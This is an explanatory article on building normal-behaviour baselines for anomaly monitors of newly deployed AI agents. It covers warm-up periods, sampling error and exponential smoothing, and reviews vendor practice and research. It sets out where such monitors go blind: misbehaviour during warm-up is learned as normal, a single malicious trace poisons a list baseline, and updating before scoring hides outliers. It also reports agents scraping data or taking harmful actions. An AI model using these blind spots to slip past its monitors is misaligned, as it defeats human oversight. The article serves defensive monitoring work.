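# Estimating Normal-Behaviour Baselines for Anomaly Detection in Newly Deployed AI Agents

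## What a behavioural baseline is and why a new agent lacks one

Behavioural anomaly detection compares what a user, machine or program is doing with what it usually does, and raises an alarm when the difference is large. Security teams have long used it on people's accounts, for example to flag a sign-in from an unfamiliar country even when the password is correct. They now also use it on AI agents. Here, an agent is a language model that acts through tools (such as a database query, an e-mail client or a web browser), together with its instructions, memory and permissions.

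Anomaly detection needs an estimate of an agent's usual behaviour, called the baseline. A monitor can compute one from the logs of an agent that has been in service for ten months. An agent that went live yesterday has almost no logs, and its operators most want a working alarm during its first weeks, when they know least about it.

### From trace to alarm

An agent works in sessions, each of which is one run on one assignment, from request to finish. A session leaves a trace, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Operators cannot always obtain the whole trace. *TraceAegis* (2025), which describes an anomaly detector for agents, points out that prompts and internal reasoning are often confidential. Its detector therefore uses only what a network gateway can log, which is each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. It labels each execution path as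 normal or abnormal.

A statistical monitor computes features from each trace, which are numbers or categories such as the count of tool calls. It estimates the distribution of these features over past sessions, and this distribution is the baseline. For each new session, it measures how far the features lie from the baseline (the anomaly score) and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

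Suppose a customer-support agent handles two kinds of session. In a "lookup" session, it finds an order or a policy and answers, making an average of 4 tool calls with a standard deviation of 2. In a "research" session, it pieces together a disputed case from many records, making an average of 30 calls with a standard deviation of 8. Lookups make up 90% of sessions and research 10%. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the arithmetic below treats the calls within each kind of session as normally distributed, although real call counts are whole numbers, cannot fall below zero and may well have a long upper tail.

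Suppose a lookup session makes 12 calls. That is 8 calls, or 4 standard deviations, above the mean, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 raises an alarm. If call counts follow a normal distribution, about 1 in 740 harmless lookup sessions (0.135%) would exceed the threshold. This is the nominal false-alarm rate, the share of normal sessions expected to raise an alarm by design, and the actual rate can be very different.

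Suppose the monitor cannot tell a lookup from research and fits one baseline to all sessions. The pooled mean is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 calls and the pooled standard deviation is 8.4, so the monitor flags sessions with more than roughly 32 calls. About 41% of ordinary research sessions exceed that threshold. They make up 4% of all sessions, thirty times the nominal rate. The lookup with 12 calls scores only 0.6 and is not flagged. These errors occur because the monitor fits a single bell curve to two kinds of work. More data would not fix them, since the calculation already uses the true mean and standard deviation.

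### Features and distances

Different features need different measures of distance. These are the common pairings.

| Feature | Example | Usual distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Tool calls or errors per session | z-score: the new value minus the baseline mean, divided by the baseline standard deviation |
| Duration | Seconds per session or between calls | z-score, often on logarithms, so that a few very long sessions do not dominate |
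| Tool shares | Proportion of calls that go to each tool | Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average log-ratio of new share to baseline share, weighted by the new shares; or Jensen–Shannon divergence: the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two sets of shares from their midpoint |
| Order of calls | How often a refund follows an identity check | The same divergences, computed on the frequencies with which one call follows another; or edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another |
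| Text embedding | A list of numbers that represents the meaning of a request | Cosine distance: one minus the cosine of the angle between the new vector and the baseline's average vector |

The z-score is (x − μ)/σ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of new tool shares P from baseline shares Q is D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), summed over the tools. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 is the midpoint. The cosine distance between vectors u and v is 1 − u·v/(|u||v|).

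The choice between the two divergences matters for a new agent. The support agent's calls might normally go 70% to order search, 25% to the help pages and 5% to refunds, then shift one week to 50%, 30% and 20%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would be 0.16 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.034. Both are finite, and either measure works in this case.

Suppose the baseline rests on the agent's first 20 calls. If calls are independent, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them was a refund. The baseline share of refunds is then zero, so the first routine refund makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence infinite, the worst possible score. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, because it compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two, which gives some weight to every tool that appears in either. A monitor can also keep the Kullback–Leibler measure and add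 a small invented count to every tool, which means assuming something about the agent before seeing its data.

Each of these features leaves something out. The counts and shares don't change if an agent opens the wrong customer's file with the usual tool and in the usual number of calls. Embeddings have the opposite weakness, because a week of questions about a new product will move the average vector even though the agent is behaving exactly as before. The assignment also matters because, as Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* notes, a log entry for an opened file records the action, while the assignment helps explain whether the agent had a reason to open it.

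### Why the early baseline is poor

A new agent's baseline can be wrong because there are few observations, because the agent behaves differently from run to run on the same task, or because its work is still changing. These problems occur together and are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

With few observations, a baseline can miss a whole category of normal work, as well as give an imprecise average. After ten sessions, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the support agent has done no research. Its baseline then describes only lookups, and the first research session, with a typical 30 calls, scores 13. A margin of error computed from the ten lookups would not reveal the gap. Waiting before scoring makes such gaps rarer.

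Waiting to collect more data doesn't help when an agent runs only briefly. Help Net Security cites a software company's security chief, who described AI activity that lasted just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. An agent created for a single job has only one session, which is not enough to build a baseline for that agent alone. The security team may not be able to tell which agent produced the traffic.

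Variation between runs, by contrast, persists however much data the monitor collects. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents built on four models the same 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Across 8,000 runs, the agents produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions for every ten identical attempts. Runs of the agents built on Llama diverged most often at the second step, in about half the tasks. These were short question-answering tasks in a test setting, so the figures do not carry over to a support desk, but they do show that a changed sequence of calls is weak evidence that the agent has changed.

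How much variation a monitor has to tolerate depends on the feature it watches. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes between similarity of tool sequences, consistency of the arguments passed to the tools, and agreement in the final output. An agent might call the same tools in the same order every time but phrase its search queries differently on each run. Its baseline would then be narrow for tool sequences and wide for arguments. More data would improve the estimate of how much the arguments vary but would not reduce that variation, which limits how small a deviation in the arguments the monitor can detect.

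Mehta's agents answered 82–87% of questions correctly on tasks where they took at most two different paths, compared with 41–65% on tasks where they took four or more. An unusual path is therefore somewhat more likely to accompany a mistake, but a mistake on a trivia question is very different from the misuse or compromise that a security monitor is meant to detect.

A new agent's work also tends to change in its first weeks, as operators rewrite its instructions, connect new tools and widen its permissions, and users discover what it is good for. *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar article by a field security chief at the vendor Exabeam, describes an agent that starts by retrieving information and later gains authority to trigger more consequential business processes. It concludes that agents' baselines are "subject to change at any point". That is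 opinion from someone whose employer sells behavioural analytics, but it is easy to see how such changes would shift a baseline.

Replacing the underlying model can have the same effect. Mehta found that average run length varied roughly eightfold across models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems. Even if an operator keeps the agent's name, tools and instructions, most of the baseline's information about call counts may no longer apply after a model change.

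Even with the model fixed, an agent's measured behaviour can depend more on the kinds of task it receives than on how it handles them. The variance of the support agent's call count is 70.8, and 60.8 of that (86%) comes from the difference in average call count between lookups and research sessions. If customers bring more disputed cases, the figures will change a lot even if the agent handles each case as it did before.

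A shortage of data is a reason to keep every session on record, but a change in the agent's work is a reason to discard the old sessions, because they describe a job the agent no longer does. Ten unusual sessions in the second week could come from either situation, and a monitor cannot easily distinguish the two.

### Practice in 2026

Security teams report trouble establishing behavioural baselines for AI agents, though the best-known figures come from a company that sells a product for doing so. In November 2026 the security firm Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to the firm's announcement, 46% called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. Four months earlier, the firm had launched a product that builds a baseline for each AI tool and agent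 and flags deviations, as described in Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026).

Press accounts of the survey differ slightly. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, repeats the 46% figure but describes these respondents as unable to establish safe baselines, which is a stronger claim than that they rated themselves poorly. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour. Neither account explains the 2.4-point difference, which may come from different survey questions and is too small to change the overall finding.

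Help Net Security reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the same task, which leaves only about one in seven in between. So few middling ratings may mean that respondents understood "baseline" differently, and an opinion survey provides no way to check their baselines against logs. Roughly half said that they maintain baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Patricia Titus, a field security chief at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many organisations lack a good inventory of their agents. If so, these organisations have a problem to solve before they can start estimating baselines.

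False alarms are a heavy burden for these teams. Just over half of the respondents said that an anomaly, whether or not an agent caused it, typically takes at least four hours from detection to the end of the investigation and repair. When anomalies take that long to handle, a monitor cannot send a person every statistical outlier. Google addresses this by putting a language model between the monitor and the person.

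Google presented Agent Anomaly Detection at its 2026 Cloud Next conference (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*) and offers it in private preview. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, fast statistical and lightweight machine-learning detectors first flag unusual sessions. A more compute-intensive analysis then examines only those sessions and produces a plain-language explanation of its verdict. Where necessary, a further step inspects individual tool calls. The whole process runs on logs, separately from the agent's live work, so it doesn't delay the agent.

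Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes one case. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly with different offsets until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. Nothing fails, and the agent breaks no explicit rule. The system's first pass flags the session for its call volume and repetition. The language model then reads the full exchange, identifies systematic scraping and reports a critical finding with a stated probability of 95%. The example illustrates how the product works but does not measure its accuracy.

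This arrangement reduces the harm from a baseline that is too narrow, but not from one that is too broad. If the first pass uses too narrow a baseline, some harmless sessions go to the language model, which classifies them as normal, and the only loss is some extra computation. If the baseline is too broad, the suspicious session never reaches the model, and nobody learns that it was missed. The support agent's 12-call lookup would be missed this way if it were scored against the pooled baseline. A new agent's baseline can be too narrow or too broad, depending on which sessions happened to come first. According to Google Cloud's overview, an agent must have produced some telemetry before it can be enrolled, but the overview specifies no minimum number of sessions.

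## How long to observe before scoring: the warm-up period

The simplest response to a shortage of data is to wait for more. During a warm-up period, a monitor records what an agent does but withholds its alarms or marks them as provisional. Operators have to decide when to end this period, and published warm-up periods range from 20 interactions to 30 days.

### What happens during a warm-up

NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation of an open-source agent project, describes a 24-hour warm-up. The monitor opens a profile when an operator creates the agent. During the warm-up, it counts tool calls and messages and lists every tool, network domain and file path the agent uses, but raises no alerts. It checks the profile's age at each event. Once 24 hours have passed, it raises an alert if the current hour's tool calls exceed three times the hourly average, or if the agent uses a tool,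 domain or path that isn't on the list.

According to the documentation, the warm-up lasts 24 hours so that it covers the agent's daily routine. An agent that checks email at 7 a.m. and compiles a digest at 6 p.m. needs a full day to show both habits. The documentation also describes false alarms as inevitable for the first few days after the warm-up, which suggests that one day is too short.

The clock also runs while the agent is idle. If an operator creates an agent on Friday evening and first uses it on Monday, the warm-up has ended with an empty profile, and the first use of every tool triggers an alert.

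### When to stop

A warm-up of fixed length can cover complete daily or weekly cycles, but the amount of data it collects depends on how busy the agent is. The monitor can instead wait for a fixed number of sessions, though these may not span a full cycle. If the support agent from the running example handles 20 sessions a day, a 20-session warm-up covers only one day, which may be unusual. The monitor can also end the warm-up once its estimates reach a set precision, so more variable agents get a longer warm-up.

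A warm-up rule can combine elapsed time with the amount of data collected. For human accounts, Microsoft ends the learning period after 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. This caps the wait, but a person who logs in only twice in those 14 days finishes the period with two logins on record. Waiting for whichever comes later would guarantee both 14 days and 10 logins, but the wait would be long for rarely used accounts.

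The warm-up period should also be measured for each agent rather than for the machine it runs on. ARMO, a security vendor, points out that pods (the short-lived units in which Kubernetes runs software) restart faster than a baseline can settle, so a profile that starts afresh with each pod never finishes its warm-up. Different features can finish warming up at different times. In Trend Micro's endpoint-security software, which monitors ordinary computers, the detector for scripts can already be active while the one for user logins still has three days of learning left. An AI agent's monitor could also activate its detectors at different times, since average call counts settle long before the list of rarely used tools is complete.

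### Precision and the effective number of sessions

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value due to random sampling. For n independent sessions, the standard error of the mean is σ/√n, and for normal data the standard error of the standard deviation is about σ/√(2(n−1)). The support agent's lookup sessions have a mean of 4 calls and a standard deviation of 2, so an alarm threshold three standard deviations above the mean should be 10 calls. The last column gives the standard error of that threshold when the monitor has to estimate it.

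| Lookup sessions | Error of the mean | Error of the standard deviation | Error of the 10-call threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.3 |

Most of the threshold's error comes from the estimated standard deviation, because the monitor multiplies it by three. A warm-up that ends as soon as the mean looks stable is therefore too short to set the alarm threshold.

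The normal formula also underestimates how many sessions are needed when the data have a long tail, as they do if the monitor pools lookups with research sessions. The standard error of the standard deviation is then about (σ/2)√((K−1)/n), where K is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the z-score. K is 3 for a normal distribution and about 10.5 for the pooled data. Estimating the standard deviation to within 10% (one standard error) takes 51 sessions under the normal formula and about 240 for the pooled data.

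A precision rule is also weak because the monitor has to estimate σ from the same few sessions. Suppose the warm-up ends when the standard error of the mean falls below half a call. With the true pooled standard deviation of 8.4, that takes about 280 sessions. But there is a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) that the first 16 sessions are all lookups. The estimated standard deviation is then about 2, so the monitor ends the warm-up at around session 16 with a baseline that includes no research sessions.

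All these formulas assume independent sessions, but sessions on the same day often resemble each other. A delivery failure, for example, can send twenty customers to the support desk with the same complaint. If sessions come in batches of m, and any two sessions in a batch have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is (σ²/n)(1 + (m−1)ρ). The effective n is therefore n/(1 + (m−1)ρ), the number of independent sessions that would give the same variance.

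With 20 sessions a day for ten days and a within-day correlation of 0.3, the 200 sessions are equivalent to about 30 independent ones. Raising the volume to 100 a day gives 1,000 sessions over the same period, but these are equivalent to only about 33 independent ones. Ten more days at the original volume would double the effective sample size from 30 to about 60. This difference is the best argument for a time-based rule on a busy agent.

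Observations are even more correlated when several agents work together. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) treats each run of interacting agents as a single observation in its main analysis, because agents in one run share an evolving history. Likewise, a monitor that watches five cooperating agents during one assignment has collected closer to one independent session of data than five.

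### Coverage

If sessions are independent, the chance that the support agent's baseline contains no research is 35% after ten sessions and still about 12% (0.9²⁰) after 20. It takes 29 sessions for the chance to fall below 5%, and more if research sessions come in clusters.

If an operator has watched n sessions without seeing a certain event, the event could still occur in up to about 3/n of sessions, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate p, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1−p) is about −p when p is small. After 20 sessions the bound is 15% (13.9% exactly), so a run of 20 lookups is consistent with research making up a tenth of the work. Bounding an event's rate at one session in a thousand takes 3,000 sessions without it, or 150 days for this agent.

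The rule of three requires the operator to name the event in advance. The Good–Turing estimate instead gives the chance that the next call goes to *any* tool not yet seen. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper by Good, which reported work with Alan Turing. The estimate is N₁/n, the number of tools seen exactly once divided by the number of calls. Suppose the agent's first 80 calls were 56 order searches, 19 visits to the help pages, 3 refunds, 1 address change and 1 voucher. Two tools appear once, so the estimate is 2/80, or 2.5% per call. Over a four-call session, the chance of meeting a new tool is nearly 10%.

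A tool that makes up a share p of calls appears exactly once in n+1 calls with probability (n+1)p(1−p)ⁿ. Dividing by n+1 gives p(1−p)ⁿ, the probability that the first n calls miss the tool and the next one uses it. Summing over all tools shows that the expected number of tools used exactly once in n+1 calls, divided by n+1, equals the expected probability that the next call after n uses a new tool. *Forking* (2026) sets out this identity and adds that the usual version, N₁/n, always equals 1 after a single call.

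The estimate is rough at warm-up sample sizes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates McAllester and Ortiz's guarantee that, for n observations, the true chance of something new differs from its expected value by more than ε in a given direction with probability at most exp(−nε²). For 80 calls and an ε of ten percentage points, that bound is 45%, too high to give much assurance. The guarantee also assumes independent observations, and calls within a session aren't independent.

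Good–Turing can also fail completely when there are only a few kinds of behaviour. It uses rare kinds already seen as evidence of rare kinds still unseen. After 20 lookups and no research, no kind of session has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next session is of a new kind is zero, when the true chance is 10%. The rule of three is safer in that case.

A smoothed Good–Turing estimator predicts how many new items further observation would reveal. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used it to estimate how many theorems language models could produce beyond those already in their output. An operator could use the estimator to judge whether a third week of warm-up would reveal enough new behaviour to justify the delay, though the paper's experiments used samples of about 100,000.

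Coverage matters most for a monitor whose baseline is a list of observed behaviours. *TraceAegis* arranges an agent's tools in levels and records when one tool triggers another on the next level down and when two tools on the same level can run in either order. In its clinic example, the agent may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, but the detector treats the two as interchangeable only after past traces have shown both orders. New traces can add relations but never remove any, so R(L₁ ∪ L₂) ⊇ R(L₁) ∪ R(L₂), where R(L) is the set of relations found in the traces L.

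Such a baseline has no standard error, and its main fault early on is that it is incomplete. *TraceAegis* had 1,300 benign traces for each of its two test scenarios, which a new agent would rarely have. With the DeepSeek-V3 model, the clinic results are consistent with a test on 300 benign and 300 abnormal traces, in which the detector caught 289 of the abnormal traces and wrongly flagged 10 of the benign ones. That would leave up to 1,000 benign traces for building the baseline, which the support agent would take 50 days to produce. The paper gives no results for smaller baselines.

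### Recommended lengths

The most specific advice comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting 2 to 4 weeks of data before setting thresholds on metrics such as tokens per session and tool-call frequency, because detectors with too little history raise false alarms and staff then lose confidence in the whole system. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* gives the same range for behavioural metrics such as tool selection and the number of reasoning steps, and asks for a "representative" period.

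Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, suggest waiting at least 30 days before tuning detection rules, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. Microsoft also builds a baseline for each AI agent, but its documentation for that feature gives no learning period.

| Source | Stated length | Sessions for the support agent, at 20 a day |
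|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | 24 hours | 20 |
| AWS | 2 to 4 weeks | 280 to 560 |
| Help Net Security, on the AWS and SANS guidance | At least 30 days | 600 or more |

AWS gives no data to support its range, but the arithmetic above suggests it is sensible for this agent. Even the lower end covers each weekday twice and puts an upper bound of about 1% on the frequency of any kind of session not yet seen, though it would still miss a month-end rush. The advice is of little use for an agent that runs twice a week, because four weeks yields only eight sessions.

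### Can a short baseline look like drift?

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, used a far shorter baseline, the first 20 interactions of each workflow. The study concerns drift, a gradual change in agents' behaviour over long use. All of its data come from simulations of 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, with agents patterned on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's limitations section describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, but the method section makes clear that they are synthetic.

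Rath scored later behaviour over rolling windows of 50 interactions with an Agent Stability Index, on which 1 means perfect stability. The index is a weighted average of 12 measures, including the similarity of outputs, the choice and order of tools, agreement between agents, and the rate of human intervention. It fell below 0.85, which Rath counts as detectable drift, after a median of 73 interactions, and half of the onsets came between 52 and 114. This cut-off is more lenient than Rath's rule for detecting drift, which requires a score below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

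These numbers are suspiciously close to the limits of the method. The first 50-interaction window free of baseline data runs from interaction 21 to interaction 70, so the median onset comes only three interactions after that window ends. A window that ends at interaction 52 still contains 18 of the 20 baseline interactions. As the end of the window moves from interaction 50 to interaction 70, the overlap with the baseline falls from 20 interactions to none, which alone should lower the measured similarity even if the agent never changes.

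An error in the baseline could add to this. Even if an agent with k tools doesn't change, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its tool shares in the first 20 calls and in 50 later ones averages roughly (k−1)(1/20 + 1/50)/8 by chance. For five tools that is 0.035, and the support agent's real shift towards refunds, in the earlier example, scored 0.034. A 20-call baseline can therefore produce an apparent change as large as a genuine one, mostly because of the baseline's 1/20 term. Waiting for three bad windows in a row would not help much, because every window is compared with the same faulty baseline and neighbouring windows share most of their data.

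Baseline error cannot explain everything that Rath reports. A fixed error produces a fixed offset, but the simulated index kept falling, by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. However, a simulation contains whatever decline its author builds in, so the index's fall is not evidence that real agents decline the same way. *Drift No More?* (2025) tested real models and found that divergence levelled off instead of growing without limit, both on rewriting tasks and on τ-bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations.

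One way to check is to run the same agent repeatedly without changing anything and see how much its behaviour varies. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measures this replication variance first and counts only the excess as drift. The variation can be large. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the share of distinct outputs among repeated runs could be as low as 0.09 with the model's randomness setting at zero and as high as 1.0 at 0.7. Rath could have held some simulated agents constant and counted how many still fell below 0.85, but the paper reports no such test.

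### Misbehaviour in the warm-up data

A longer warm-up reduces all these errors, but it doesn't help if the agent misbehaves from the start. Suppose a faulty instruction makes the support agent send a copy of each customer's record to an outside address, which adds one call per session. The baseline mean for lookups becomes 5 calls instead of 4, and a typical leaking session scores zero. After someone repairs the fault, sessions that no longer leak data look slightly unusual.

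Occasional misbehaviour during the warm-up does damage in another way, by inflating the mean and standard deviation used to set the alarm threshold. If 19 of 20 warm-up lookups are ordinary and one takes 40 calls, the mean rises to 5.8 and the standard deviation to about 8, which moves the threshold from 10 calls to about 30. The median and other robust statistics would limit the influence of that one session, but they would also discount the occasional legitimate research session.

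A single malicious trace is enough to corrupt a baseline like that of *TraceAegis*, because later good behaviour never removes the malicious sequence of calls from the record. NabaOS has this problem even after the warm-up. It adds a new tool or path to its known list on first use, so only that first use triggers an alert.

Vendors' advice tends to assume that an agent's behaviour during the warm-up period is normal. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* tells operators to establish baselines "during normal operation", which requires them to know already that the operation is normal. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) lists "baseline normalisation" as a weakness of conventional machine-learning detectors in computer networks, where many automated programs are quiet and steady by design and never deviate sharply from their past behaviour.

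### Early behaviour that does not last

Even clean warm-up data can misrepresent later use, because people give an agent less freedom while they are new to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without case-by-case approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. A baseline from the first weeks would therefore come mostly from sessions in which people still approved some of the agent's actions one by one.

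Agents can also behave differently early in a conversation. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) wrote 400 requests for agents in 16 simulated settings to do something harmful, such as commit fraud or gain unauthorised access. They presented each request after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks in the same conversation. A language model judged whether the agent took or intended harmful action. They repeated the 3,200 cases three times on each of seven open models.

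All seven models were safer after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B avoided harm in 5.7% of cases when the harmful request came first, 55.1% after five ordinary tasks and 57.8% after twenty. The larger Gemma 4 model, the safest, went from 82.9% to 91.8%. The figures include small reversals, although Sun and colleagues call the rise monotonic. Most models still showed large gains when random text replaced the agent's earlier replies, so the researchers conclude that ordinary requests in the history matter more than the agent's own answers. The average gains on two existing safety benchmarks were 23 and 8 points.

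"Early" here means early in a conversation, not soon after deployment. An agent that starts a new conversation for every task returns to this early stage each time, however long it has been deployed. This is a problem for a baseline when conversation length differs between the warm-up and later use, for example if an operator tests the agent with one task per conversation and users then keep a conversation open all day. Sun and colleagues recommend giving the agent 5 to 10 ordinary tasks at the start of a session to make it safer. An operator who adopts that advice after setting the baseline changes the behaviour that the baseline describes. However, the study measured responses to harmful requests, and it remains open whether call counts or tool shares shift in the same way.

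Recording each task's position in its conversation would let a monitor compare it with tasks at the same position. This doesn't solve the general problem, because data collected during the warm-up can't include behaviour from later on.

### Protection during the warm-up

Operators can review the warm-up traces before accepting them as normal. If a reviewer reads 60 randomly chosen traces and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the share of bad traces. Such a review would probably catch an agent that leaks data in every session, provided the reviewer recognises the leak, but it could easily miss a single theft. For a baseline made of lists, checking every entry is better, since a new agent has probably used only a few dozen tools and domains. This requires the monitor to keep the entries in readable form. NabaOS stores file paths only as cryptographic hashes,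 which protects privacy but prevents a reviewer from reading them.

Fixed limits need no baseline, so they can apply from the first session. The AWS and SANS specialists favour default-deny, under which an agent can make only the tool calls that a written policy allows, and they send high-impact actions to a person for approval. As Help Net Security notes, this works while the behavioural baseline is still incomplete, when the riskiest agents are already running. For the support agent, the policy might block all e-mail to outside addresses and stop any session at 100 calls. The e-mail block would have prevented the leak that the statistical baseline learned as normal. Neither limit would stop the agent from opening the wrong customer's file with a tool it is allowed to use.

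## Updating the baseline by exponential smoothing

When the warm-up ends, the operator can freeze the baseline or keep updating it with each new session. A common way to update it is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a running average that gives older sessions progressively less weight. The monitor stores only a mean and a variance for each feature. The baseline adjusts as the agent's work changes, but it also adjusts to behaviour that is slowly going wrong.

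### Score first, then update

Let xₜ be the number of tool calls in session t and mₜ the baseline mean after that session. The update is

mₜ = (1−α)mₜ₋₁ + αxₜ

where α, the smoothing constant, is the weight of the newest session. With α = 0.1, the newest session counts for 10%, the one before it for 9% and the one before that for 8.1%. Finch (2009), in *Incremental calculation of weighted mean and variance*, derives the matching update for the variance:

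vₜ = (1−α)[vₜ₋₁ + α(xₜ − mₜ₋₁)²]

The score of session t should use only data from earlier sessions, so it is (xₜ − mₜ₋₁)/√vₜ₋₁. Updating the baseline before scoring can hide an anomaly. Suppose the baseline for lookups has a mean of 4 calls and a standard deviation of 2, and a lookup makes 40 calls. If the monitor scores the session before updating, the score is 18. If it updates first, the mean rises to 7.6 and the standard deviation to 11, and the score is 2.95, just under a threshold of 3.

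A more extreme session would not have raised the alarm either. Updating the baseline before scoring the session changes a score of z to √(1−α)·z/√(1+αz²), which is always below √((1−α)/α). For α = 0.1 this limit is 3, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would never raise an alarm.

Published designs differ on whether to update the baseline before measuring an observation's deviation from it. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), which tests a monitor on simulated employees, computes each user's mean from earlier observations only, with α = 0.08. The algorithm in Shukla's *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) updates the EWMA first and then measures the distance from it. At the default weight of 0.25, this shrinks every deviation to three-quarters of its size.

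Shukla advises operators to choose the alarm multiplier during a quiet period. This would compensate for a constant shrinkage, but not for a standard deviation that the outlier has just inflated. Shukla reports a false-alarm rate of 0.9% on simulated goal drift, compared with 4.5% for fixed thresholds. The paper's sensitivity tests vary the smoothing weight, the window length and the threshold, but not the order of the steps.

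### The first sessions

An EWMA needs a starting value, and the obvious choice is the first observation. Each update multiplies that observation's weight by 1−α, so its weight after n updates is (1−α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, the weight is still 35% after ten updates. If the support agent's first session is research with 30 calls and the next ten are lookups with 4 calls each, the EWMA is 13.1. The plain mean of the same eleven sessions is 6.4, close to the true mean of 6.6.

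The loss of precision follows from the weights. A weighted mean of independent observations has variance σ²Σw², where the weights w sum to one, and a plain mean of n observations has variance σ²/n. The effective number of observations is therefore 1/Σw². After n updates the weights give

Σw² = (1−α)²ⁿ + [α/(2−α)]·[1 − (1−α)²ⁿ]

For α = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 0.122 + 0.046 = 0.168, so the estimate is about as precise as a plain mean of 6 independent observations, even though it uses 11.

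The initial estimate of the variance is worse than that of the mean. A routine in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, uses Finch's formula, starting with the mean at the first value and the variance at zero. A monitor that did the same would divide by zero when it scored the second session. Even after one update, the variance averages only 18% of its true value, so the early scores are far too high. Dividing the variance by 1−Σw² removes this bias.

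One remedy for the mean is to give the nth observation a weight of max(1/n, α). A weight of 1/n reproduces the plain mean, in which, as *Online adaptive estimation of mean and variance* (2013) points out, old observations always count as much as new ones. With α = 0.1, the monitor therefore computes a plain mean for the first ten sessions and an EWMA after that.

Another remedy is to start the average at zero and correct for the resulting bias. After n sessions, the weights on the real observations sum to 1−(1−α)ⁿ, and the initial zero has the remaining weight. If α = 0.1 and every session makes 4 calls, the uncorrected average after 11 sessions is only 2.7. Dividing it by 1−(1−α)ⁿ, here 0.686, gives the correct value of 4. The table compares the effective number of observations for α = 0.1.

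| Sessions so far | First session as start | Weight max(1/n, α) | Zero start, corrected | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 11 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 11 |
| 20 | 14.3 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 20 |
| 50 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 50 |

The monitor can also start from a prior, such as the average of similar agents. The prior then has the weight that the first session would have had, which is 35% after ten sessions and less than 10% after 22. This helps if the prior is right. However, how quickly the prior fades depends only on α, not on how much the operator trusts it.

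All the EWMA columns in the table level off at (2−α)/α, which is 19 for α = 0.1. However long the agent runs, its baseline is about as imprecise as one from a 20-session warm-up, with an error of roughly one call in the alarm threshold. For the support agent, 19 sessions also cover less than a day. Lowering α to 0.02 raises the ceiling to 99, but starting the baseline from the first session alone then does much more harm. After 50 updates, that session still carries 36% of the weight, and the baseline is only as precise as an average of 7 equally weighted sessions, although it has used 51.

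### Smoothing the signal instead of the baseline

An EWMA baseline compares each raw new session with a smoothed average of past sessions, so the reference moves. The EWMA control chart, a tool from factory quality control, uses the same formula to smooth the incoming signal and compares the result with a fixed target. The chart can therefore detect a small, lasting change that would not be visible in any single session.

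Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, analyse the chart for a normally distributed signal. If Yᵢ is the ith observation, the chart plots Zᵢ = λYᵢ + (1−λ)Zᵢ₋₁, where λ plays the part of α and Z₀ is the target. It signals when Zᵢ leaves the limits

target ± Lσ√{[λ/(2−λ)]·[1 − (1−λ)²ⁱ]}

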